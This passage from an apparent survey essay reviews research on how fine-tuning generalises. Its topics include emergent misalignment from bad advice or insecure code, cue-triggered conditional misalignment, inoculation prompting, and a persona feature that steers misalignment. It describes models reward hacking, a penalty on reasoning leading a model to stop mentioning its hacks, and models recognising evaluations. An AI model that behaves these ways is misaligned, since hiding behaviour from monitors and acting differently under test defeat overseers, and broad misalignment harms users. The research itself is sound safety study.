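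In an invented case with two solutions, the simple one has a λ 30 lower than the accurate one but a loss 0.01 higher, perhaps because it does worse by 1 unit on 1% of the examples. The accurate solution becomes more probable when 0.01*n* exceeds 30 log *n*, which happens at about 31,000 examples.

| Training examples | Penalty for the simple solution's extra errors | Penalty for the accurate solution's extra complexity | More probable solution |
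|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | Simple |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | Accurate |

The switch is abrupt because the difference between the penalties is the logarithm of the odds. At 30,000 examples the odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 32,000 they are more than 6,000 to 1 against it. If the loss gap were only 0.005, the switch would happen at about 67,000 examples. So when two rules rarely conflict, the simpler one can stay in place for a long time. This fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' finding that agents in mazes kept a wrong goal when it seldom reduced their reward.

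If no training example distinguishes a restricted rule from the broad one, the loss gap is zero and no switch occurs. According to *Patterning* (2026), λ then determines which of the equally accurate solutions is favoured. The odds favouring the simpler one are about *n* raised to the power of the gap in λ, so they grow with more data. Suppose "only in medical questions" requires the network to hold ten more weights at definite values, which makes the gap in λ 5. After 6,000 medical examples, the odds against the restricted rule would be about 8 × 10^18 to 1. By this reasoning, collecting more examples from the same narrow domain makes the broad rule more likely.

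That conclusion depends on how closely ordinary training resembles Bayesian inference. Ordinary training adjusts the weights step by step and doesn't necessarily end at the most probable solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which the two behaved alike. Small transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their prompts first approached a general method with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the problems in the training set and had a higher λ. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same order in a simplified model of text. The general solution comes first, lasts longer when the training tasks are more diverse, and then gives way to a specialised one. In both cases the specialised solution fits the training data better, so enough data favour it.

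In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise, so it does not go straight to the simplest solution, although *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) finds that λ tracks the onset of generalisation. The evidence also comes mostly from small networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the validation of such measurements as preliminary, though related methods have picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

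### A failed search for the narrow solution

If a narrow solution to a fine-tuning task is as accurate as a broad one but more complex, ordinary training should rarely find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such a solution. They mainly used two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and used Phi-4 in part of the study. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

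The training data included insecure computer code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and bad car-maintenance advice from OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment. Language models had written much of this material and could have passed on hidden traits through it, so the researchers added two datasets of human answers to chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. They tested the models on 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, 320 questions about harmful behaviour and 1,414 everyday questions. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, and other language models scored the answers from 0 to 100.

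For the search, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the risky financial advice many times with different learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes during a run. Some schedules reduced the steps smoothly, some restarted partway through, and others alternately increased and reduced them. Any of these might have led the model to a solution that fitted the financial data equally well but did less harm elsewhere. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score.

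The largest difference was 16 to 17 points on the 24 original questions, but it shrank steadily as Zhang and colleagues added questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. It was 2.1 points for harmlessness and 1.5 for alignment on all 320 questions about harmful behaviour, and about 4 points on 200 everyday questions. No schedule produced a clearly less misaligned model at the same or lower loss, and misalignment generally rose as the loss on the training domain fell. Zhang and colleagues also report that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

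The failed search supports the view only weakly. It covered one model and one dataset, and varied only the size of the steps. None of the runs had extra data or an added penalty that would favour a narrow solution. The researchers say that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all cause misalignment. The search shows that the narrow solution is hard to find by accident, but it does not show that the narrow solution is more complex.

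Models trained on the most upvoted answers in the chemistry data also became broadly misaligned, although less so than those trained on the most downvoted ones. "Answer badly" is a poor description of popular answers, so the spread of a simple bad rule can hardly be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, that any further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training.

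They also found that a model's state before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will later draw harmful answers. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt, and used them to fit a statistical model that predicted harmlessness scores after fine-tuning. The statistical model accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in scores across questions, depending on the AI model and the data. An unrestricted rule of "answer badly" would not obviously produce this pattern, though some of the pattern may arise because bad answers do more harm on some questions than on others.

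A last comparison fits the simplicity view better. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, more so where the two sets already overlapped in the original model. At a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for randomly chosen directions. At the final layer, the overlap accounted for only 26%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied examples it can tell apart to learn when a behaviour should not apply.

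### One bias behind sound and false inferences

A preference for shared patterns can also explain why models draw conclusions that nobody taught them. Suppose a model learns in training that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may then answer that Raul speaks French. If it instead learns that Alice writes code in Java, it may conclude that Raul does too. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a single mechanism produces both inferences. They call it *out-of-context reasoning* because the model combines facts from its training rather than its prompt.

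Huang and colleagues tested five language models with invented names, divided into five groups. Everyone in a group shared one fact, such as a city, and one implication, such as a language. The models learned the fact for every name, but the implication for only 20% of the names in each group. The researchers then asked for the missing implications and recorded where the expected answer ranked among the candidates, with 0 as the top rank. One set of pairings matched cities with their real languages, and the other four sets were arbitrary.

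| Model | True city and language | False city and language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

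A model that always put the five answers of the right kind first, but guessed among them, would average a rank of 2. The models beat that in 17 of the 20 arbitrary cases, often after seeing only four complete examples per group. Qwen-2-7B's two poor results show that models don't always make the false inference. Every model did best on the true pairings, probably because these agreed with what it had already learned.

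To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, in which the output and value matrices determine how each input word affects the prediction. They trained one version with two separate matrices and another with a single matrix in place of their product. Both versions can represent the same functions, and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the missing implications.

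The difference comes from what gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, tends to minimise in each version. With a single matrix, it minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every non-zero entry increases this norm, so an entry that the training data do not require stays at zero. With separate matrices, it minimises the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of the product's singular values. This norm tends to be small when a matrix repeats a few patterns.

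A two-by-two table shows the effect. The rows are Alice and Raul, and the columns are "Paris" and "Java". Training sets every entry to 1 except the one for Raul and Java, which is free. The Frobenius norm is 1.73 if that entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the single-matrix version leaves it at 0. The nuclear norm is 2.24 if the entry is 0 and exactly 2 if it is 1, because the two rows are then identical. The version with separate matrices therefore sets it to 1, since the rule "people who live in Paris write Java" is simpler by this measure than an exception for Raul.

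Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model scores the right implication above every wrong answer by a margin of at least the smaller of 1 and √(*m*_train/*m*_test). *m*_train is the number of names per group whose implication appears in training (complete examples), and *m*_test is the number whose implication does not (incomplete examples). With one complete example for every four incomplete ones, the guaranteed margin is half of what training enforces on the complete examples. It stays above zero as long as each group has at least one complete example, and it does not depend on whether living in Paris is related to Java. The proof covers a one-layer model with fixed attention, so it offers a possible mechanism for the larger models but doesn't show that they use it.

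### Simple for the network, not for us

Huang and colleagues' two transformers can compute the same functions and were trained on the same data, but only one generalised broadly. Simplicity therefore depends on how a learner represents its rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about science, where an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another.

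A rule that takes a few words to state in English can be very complex for a network. Mingard's example is parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are "on". In his network, the shortest form of parity over all seven inputs has 448 conditions. Without weight decay, the network never did better than chance on parity over six or seven inputs, and for seven inputs, more training data made its predictions on new cases worse. So "answer badly" may not be a simple rule for a language model, even though the phrase is short.

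A broader rule is simpler if it drops a condition, but more complex if it adds an alternative. In Mingard's terms, "answer badly if the question is medical or legal" has two conditions, one more than the narrower rule about medicine alone. The simplicity view therefore predicts that a learner will jump from one domain to all of them, with no preference for stopping at a few related ones. Bayesian reasoning can even count narrow rules as simpler and favour them for that reason. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a simpler model as one that makes a narrower range of predictions and so may give the observed data a higher probability. The size principle uses the same reasoning.

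Adding domains to the training data should make the restricted rule more complex, because it has to list them all, while the broad rule, "answer badly", stays the same. This fits a finding in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increases broad misalignment. The paper gives a different explanation, that fine-tuning activates a *persona*, a consistent pattern of behaviour that the model could already take on. The two explanations are compatible if the broad rule is simple to represent because the persona already exists.

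Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence against an unrestricted rule in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and scored the answers to 822 ordinary user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far its activations in the original model lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result, but the correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

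Two of their other experiments are hard to reconcile with any rule a person would state in a few words. When they rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. When they added random fragments of text to the end of eight test questions, the harmfulness score for the same question varied by more than 50 points out of 100 on average in each of the four models they examined.

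These results are evidence against the rule "answer badly everywhere", but not against simplicity bias itself. An effect that fades with distance from the training domain may be easier for a network to represent than a sharp boundary around medicine. If so, simplicity would explain why behaviour spreads beyond that domain without implying that it spreads everywhere. However, almost any pattern of generalisation can be called simple after the fact, which weakens this reply. To test the view, researchers would need to measure the complexity of the competing solutions before they see which one a model learns.

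### Competence and values

A preference for simple rules might help AI systems stay competent in new situations more than it helps them keep the right goals. Mistaken beliefs about the world hurt an agent's performance on nearly every task, so nearly every task gives it feedback that corrects them. An agent that understands the world but has the wrong goal gets no such correction unless somebody checks what it is pursuing. Facts about the world are also useful for many tasks, so a compact and accurate model of the world is a good way to fit many kinds of training data. CoinRun agents, for example, kept their skill at avoiding obstacles while they ran past the coin.

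*A central AI alignment problem* argues that when an AI system's capabilities suddenly improve, its alignment will prove shallow and fail to generalise. The essay's main analogy, which Langosco and colleagues also use, is with evolution. Humans did not adopt reproductive success as their aim even once they could reason about it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect this concern to the free-energy formula. Human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, so a solution that captures them may have a high λ. A rough rule that agrees with the specification in most training cases may have a much lower λ. Training could then settle on the rough rule even if the intended behaviour fits the data best, as happened in the invented case with fewer than 31,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured λ for human values and a simplified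 substitute in a large model.

The argument is weaker for a model that has already learned from human writing. Such a model must represent a good deal about what people want to predict what they write. A goal such as "do what the user intends" can use that knowledge and may need few additional weights, however complicated human intentions are. But "do what the person grading this would approve of" can use the same knowledge and may be just as simple. Where graders make mistakes, this second goal also fits the training data better, so more data of the same kind would favour it.

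## The view that what is learned stays tied to the training context

On the view that learning stays tied to its context, a network attaches a new behaviour to whatever features mark the training setting. The behaviour may then be absent in a setting where the designers need it. The simplicity argument for broad rules rests on the assumption that a restriction adds much complexity, but for a language model it may add very little. A model trained on a large share of the internet already distinguishes medical questions from legal ones and code from conversation, so a small change to its weights could make a new behaviour depend on one of those distinctions.

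Real training data often favour the restricted rule as well, because bad examples are usually mixed with many more good ones. "Answer badly when the prompt looks like this" fits such a mixture much better than "always answer badly". With enough data, the better fit outweighs the added complexity of the condition.

### How a conditional policy forms

A *conditional policy* is learned behaviour that appears only when some cue from training is present. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts a model's general tendencies and also creates tendencies linked to features of the training prompts, such as a code template. Both changes make the training answers more probable.

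An invented model with two adjustable numbers shows how these come apart. Let the log-odds of a bad answer be

*b* + *wc*

where *b* is the general tendency, *w* is the effect of the cue, and *c* is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it isn't. At the start *b* is −6 and *w* is 0. Suppose every bad example contains the cue, and training continues until the log-odds on those examples reach 2. Each example pushes *b* and *w* up by the same amount, so both rise by 4. Half of the change has gone into the general tendency, and bad answers now also appear without the cue.

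Good examples without the cue lower *b* and don't change *w*. If they come after the bad ones, *b* returns to −6 and *w* stays at 4. If the two kinds are mixed from the start, the model can fit both only by raising *w* to 8.

| Training data | Bad answers with the cue | Bad answers without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bad examples with the cue | 88% | 12% |
| The same, then good examples without the cue | 12% | 0.2% |
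| Both kinds mixed together | 88% | 0.2% |

Anyone who tests the last two models without the cue will conclude that the bad examples did nothing.

Dubiński and colleagues found much the same pattern in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained the models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3% when the researchers added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the models to give each answer as a Python string. With this prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% even when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

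Training on the good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After being trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. That is about ten times its rate without the prompt, but still low.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training recipes contained poison if the dish was fish and were safe otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

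### Lessons that stop at the training format

Good behaviour can be tied to its context in the same way. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that had learned *reward hacking* (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in the company's production training environments. They then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task with several steps. The 70% figure was the worst result among several evaluations, but a developer who had tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

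Feedback can also change the wrong part of a behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

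The model may have learned to avoid mentioning the penalised behaviour rather than to avoid doing it, since either would lower the penalty. The feedback itself was faulty, because a score that depends on the reasoning directly rewards the model for leaving the behaviour out, so this is not a clean case of goal misgeneralisation.

Even plain facts can stay tied to the form in which a model learned them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. When the researchers gave the description and asked for the name, the model was almost never right. It chose other celebrities' names, which had appeared at the end of training sentences. Yet the same model answered nearly perfectly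 when it had the whole training set in its prompt. The data contained enough information, and the model could make the inference, but fine-tuning stored the facts in a form the model could use in only one direction.

The result was less stark in a richer dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects in nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts in this dataset, perhaps because the model could work out the answer from related facts. Learning from the prompt was still better overall, although neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write out what followed from the training documents and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This closed most of the gap, and fine-tuning often did better than learning from the prompt.

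The main experiments used one model, now old, and they concern facts, not goals. Their results also seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that models that have learned which city Raul lives in readily guess which language he speaks. One possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues' questions started from the person's name, as their training sentences did.

### Inoculation prompting

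If behaviour becomes tied to cues, developers can add a cue on purpose. In *inoculation prompting*, each training example includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and developers leave this instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new requests in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

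Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. In the two-number model, suppose the instruction alone raises the log-odds of the trait from −6 to 1. To reach a target of 2, training then has to add only 1 instead of 8, so the general tendency barely changes.

Two of Tan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. In the first, on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most emergent misalignment, but a closely matched instruction that did not mention them failed to do so. In the second, they first taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, which they do not explain.

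*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on four problems: programs written to pass only the visible test, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and toxic replies. Instructions that drew out the trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases checked. The method is sensitive to wording, however. An instruction to behave as though the user's answer were right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "Behave" with "Respond".

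### How much comes from changing the prompt

Training a model with a fixed sentence in every prompt and testing it without that sentence creates a distribution shift, whatever the sentence means. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation could come from that shift alone. In that case the method would also weaken traits the developers wanted to keep.

In the invented model, adding an irrelevant sentence to every bad example creates a second cue. The rise of 8 in the log-odds now splits three ways, so the general tendency rises by 2.7 instead of 4. When both cues are absent, bad answers fall from 12% to about 3%. Under the assumptions above, an instruction that actually requests the trait would bring them down to 0.3%. Any sentence would therefore produce most of that drop.

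Wichers and colleagues tested whether a change of prompt could explain their results. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted trait did much worse than inoculation, which they take as evidence that it does not. A later replication tested the question more widely, in seven set-ups based on the two inoculation papers. One taught pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful, with about 10,000 examples. The others covered Spanish in capitals, bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking on everyday tasks, programs hard-coded to pass a test, and toxic but persuasive replies.

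The replication compared the usual inoculation instruction with two main controls. One was an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. The other was a large set of rewordings of the instruction, often thousands, which kept the request but removed the fixed wording.

Irrelevant sentences suppressed some traits in five of the seven set-ups. In the Spanish set-up they failed to do so, and made the traits appear more often on new kinds of prompt. The programming set-up was inconclusive. The fixed inoculation instruction reduced the wanted trait along with the unwanted one in six set-ups. Rewording it restored at least part of the wanted trait in five, but often had drawbacks. In the insecure-code set-up, for example, the reworded instructions did not protect against emergent misalignment. Merely training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another also lowered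 misalignment substantially in that set-up.

The replication exposed a second confound. Some inoculation instructions specified exactly the behaviour shown in the training answers, so the model could match the data by following the instruction and had almost nothing left to learn, good or bad.

These experiments used small models and one training run per condition, and they did not always reproduce the original baseline scores. One untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, where Wichers and colleagues had reported about 0.08. The replication is good evidence that conditioning on the prompt contributes to the effect of inoculation, but the size of that contribution varied too much between set-ups for a general estimate. The researchers who ran it still believe that, where the method works well, the meaning of the instruction accounts for most of the effect.

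### What remains behind the cue

After inoculation, a model can still show the unwanted trait when the training instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers all used a distinctive format. The model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of these almost never made the claim without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the instruction was present.

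Other prompts also produced the claim. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so at a substantial rate. With a different inoculation instruction, however, only prompts very close to the original instruction did so.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented term instead of ordinary words to mark the context where unsafe behaviour belonged, but reports similar leakage. After fine-tuning on risky advice, related prompts without the term still raised misalignment, though they had not done so before. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of triggers by adding the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted trait. The clean examples get varied prompts, including some that ask for the opposite behaviour, so the training data show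 where the trait does not belong.

The leak is smaller under conditions closer to those at Anthropic, which has started using inoculation to train its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself. With the inoculation instruction present at test time, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning as well as answers reduced the figure from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither the GPT-4.1 nor the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment used reinforcement learning, so the size of the leak in production training is unknown.

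### When behaviour spreads anyway

Plenty of learned behaviour does spread beyond its training context. Tan and colleagues' model learned to use Spanish and capital letters in mathematics, then used them in general conversation too. Mishra and colleagues' small Qwen model chose option A in subjects it had never trained on. Tan and colleagues say that models generalise broadly by default. GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gives misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary test questions, and to 65% when the questions resemble the coding examples.

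The last pair of figures fits both views, since the behaviour spreads but is much stronger in contexts like the one it was trained in. Whether the fine-tuning data includes examples without the behaviour seems to matter most. In all these cases of spread, the data had none. When Dubiński and colleagues added such examples, misalignment on ordinary questions almost vanished, but misalignment on prompts resembling the cue did not. Developers usually train on mixed data, so tests on models fine-tuned only on bad examples probably overstate how noticeable the bad behaviour would be in a deployed system.

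The view is also more about when a behaviour appears than what the behaviour is. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave harmful answers about earning money in the maritime industry, which has nothing to do with cooking. It behaved harmfully in a narrow range of situations, but it did a wide range of harmful things once a cue was present. The cues also generalise in ways that nobody would choose, as when a model treats an instruction and its opposite as the same trigger. Li and colleagues found that harmfulness fades with distance from the training prompts, which suggests that the boundary between situations that trigger the behaviour and those that do not is often gradual.

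### Training on the decisions that matter

If what a model learns stays close to its training context, one response is to broaden that context. Developers mostly train models on conversations and limited tasks, and hope that the resulting values will also govern decisions with far higher stakes. One proposal is to include such decisions in alignment training, so that a model practises choosing whether to accept human control, what to do if it could gain a great deal of power, and how to reason about its own goals.

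The proposal distinguishes two ways to broaden the data. One is to add new kinds of decision, and the other is to vary the details around each decision, such as its setting and length, so that the model does not tie the lesson to them. Both matter, as they do in image recognition, where a network trained on forks with three to five prongs, photographed in every light, may still fail on a fork with two. More photographs of the same forks would not help, because none of them has two prongs. A small share of unusual examples might be enough to cover such gaps.

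The main objection is that a model may learn to treat the unusual examples as tests. A scene in which a chatbot suddenly has the chance to seize power looks artificial, and "behave well in scenes like this" would fit the training data just as well as "behave well". Some critics believe that Anthropic tried something close to the proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model became better at recognising evaluations. Supporters reply that the examples were probably too few and too alike, and that more varied ones would be harder to tell from real use. Nobody has shown that using more varied examples works, partly because it is unclear which features of a situation a model responds to.

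Training for honesty raises a related difficulty, because a model that has learned from human writing may represent "honest when someone can check" separately from "honest". A person or program must check the answers during training, so both rules earn the same reward. More examples will separate the two rules only if the model believes that nobody is checking in some of them.

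## The view that pretraining decides, through personas

How much a restriction such as "only in medical questions" adds to a rule depends on what the model can already represent. A language model acquires most of what it can represent in *pretraining*, the first phase of training, when it learns to predict text from books, websites and conversations. To do this well, it has to predict what many people and fictional characters would say or do next, so a pretrained model can already imitate a wide range of characters.

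On this view, fine-tuning mostly changes which of those characters the model imitates. Training on bad medical answers makes the model more likely to respond as the sort of character who would give them, and to show that character's other habits. How far a behaviour spreads depends on the character, so more examples that fit the same character should not make it spread much further.

### The persona selection model

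Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state the view most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. Their "model" is a theory about AI assistants, and they credit its main ideas to earlier writers. They call the characters that a language model can imitate personas, and the character whose replies a chatbot produces the Assistant. A persona can behave differently in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends. The person's values must stay the same, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour.

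The forum version of *the persona selection model* sets out the theory in Bayesian terms. Pretraining produces a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted its answer and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further.

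To see how this produces broad behaviour, suppose a helpful character gives a bad medical answer 1% of the time, a careless one 30% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. The malicious character is very improbable at first, but it is the most likely of the three to produce a run of bad answers.

| Bad medical answers seen | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
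| 1 | 71.7% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 49.8% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.0% | 72.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

After five medical examples, the learner will also give malicious answers about money and politics, and another 5,000 would change little. Real training is much slower because each step adjusts the weights only slightly.

We can add a fourth character, who gives bad medical answers 90% of the time but is helpful about everything else. Such people are rare in books and on websites, so we might give it an initial probability of one in a billion. It predicts the medical answers exactly as well as the malicious character does, so the malicious character stays a million times more probable however many medical answers the learner sees. But if the fourth character answers a cookery question well 99% of the time and the malicious one 10% of the time, seven good cookery answers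 make the fourth character more probable. On this theory, a learner can therefore acquire a broad rule from purely bad data and a narrow one from mixed data, as Dubiński and colleagues found with insecure code.

Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain several other results. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states. They explain this by the fact that a person who uses those names is more likely to be living in the 19th century. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one of the first film when told that the year was 1984, when that film is set. Researchers trained a third model only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin,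 the model replied in German, although the training statements included no examples of German replies.

Inoculation prompting also fits this view. Writing insecure code is evidence of malice if nobody asked for it, but not if the user requested it. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

They also explain why training might reuse personas. Pretraining has already produced a flexible way to imitate agents with all sorts of goals, and developers mostly train for replies that a knowledgeable, polite person could have given. Adapting what pretraining produced is a simpler way to fit the data than building something new. The persona view thus depends on a kind of simplicity bias, in which pretraining determines what counts as simple.

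The theory does not require the Assistant to be a single coherent character, a model to always stay in character, or personas to explain everything an assistant does. These qualifications make the theory more plausible but harder to refute.

### Bad advice in many domains

The largest body of evidence for the view comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on advice in eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each domain, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions unrelated to the training task. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people,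 or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Training on wrong answers in each domain produced broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. The amount of misalignment was similar across the advice domains, lower for code, and slightly higher for subtle errors than for obvious ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, gives an example in which a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o's list starts with freelance work, while the list from the version trained on bad car-maintenance advice starts with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

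Wang and colleagues tested whether the loss of safety training could explain the effect by repeating the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

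In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers, which removes the worry that training answers written by a language model pass on hidden traits. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with graders that rewarded incorrect responses about code, health, law or car maintenance. The model also became misaligned in many of these domains, and a helpful-only version became much more misaligned. Later checkpoints produced more incoherent answers, so the researchers used the last checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent.

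A score gives a model much less information than a written answer does, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. The models' written reasoning gives this some support. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for bad answers sometimes described themselves as a "bad boy" or as "AntiGPT", and did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good answers.

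### Finding and steering the toxic persona

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at any point in the text. They trained it on the activations of GPT-4o's pretrained base model, so that the features would reflect what the model had learned before it became a chatbot.

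They then compared each feature's average activity on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 candidates from those whose activity had increased most. They tested each candidate by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations, and checked whether the model's answers became misaligned. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

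The strongest of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on web text containing quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal joking about his attacks. In chats, it was most active on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Steering towards the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The reduction was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code but not for the one trained on bad legal advice. The increase in the feature's activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main experiments.

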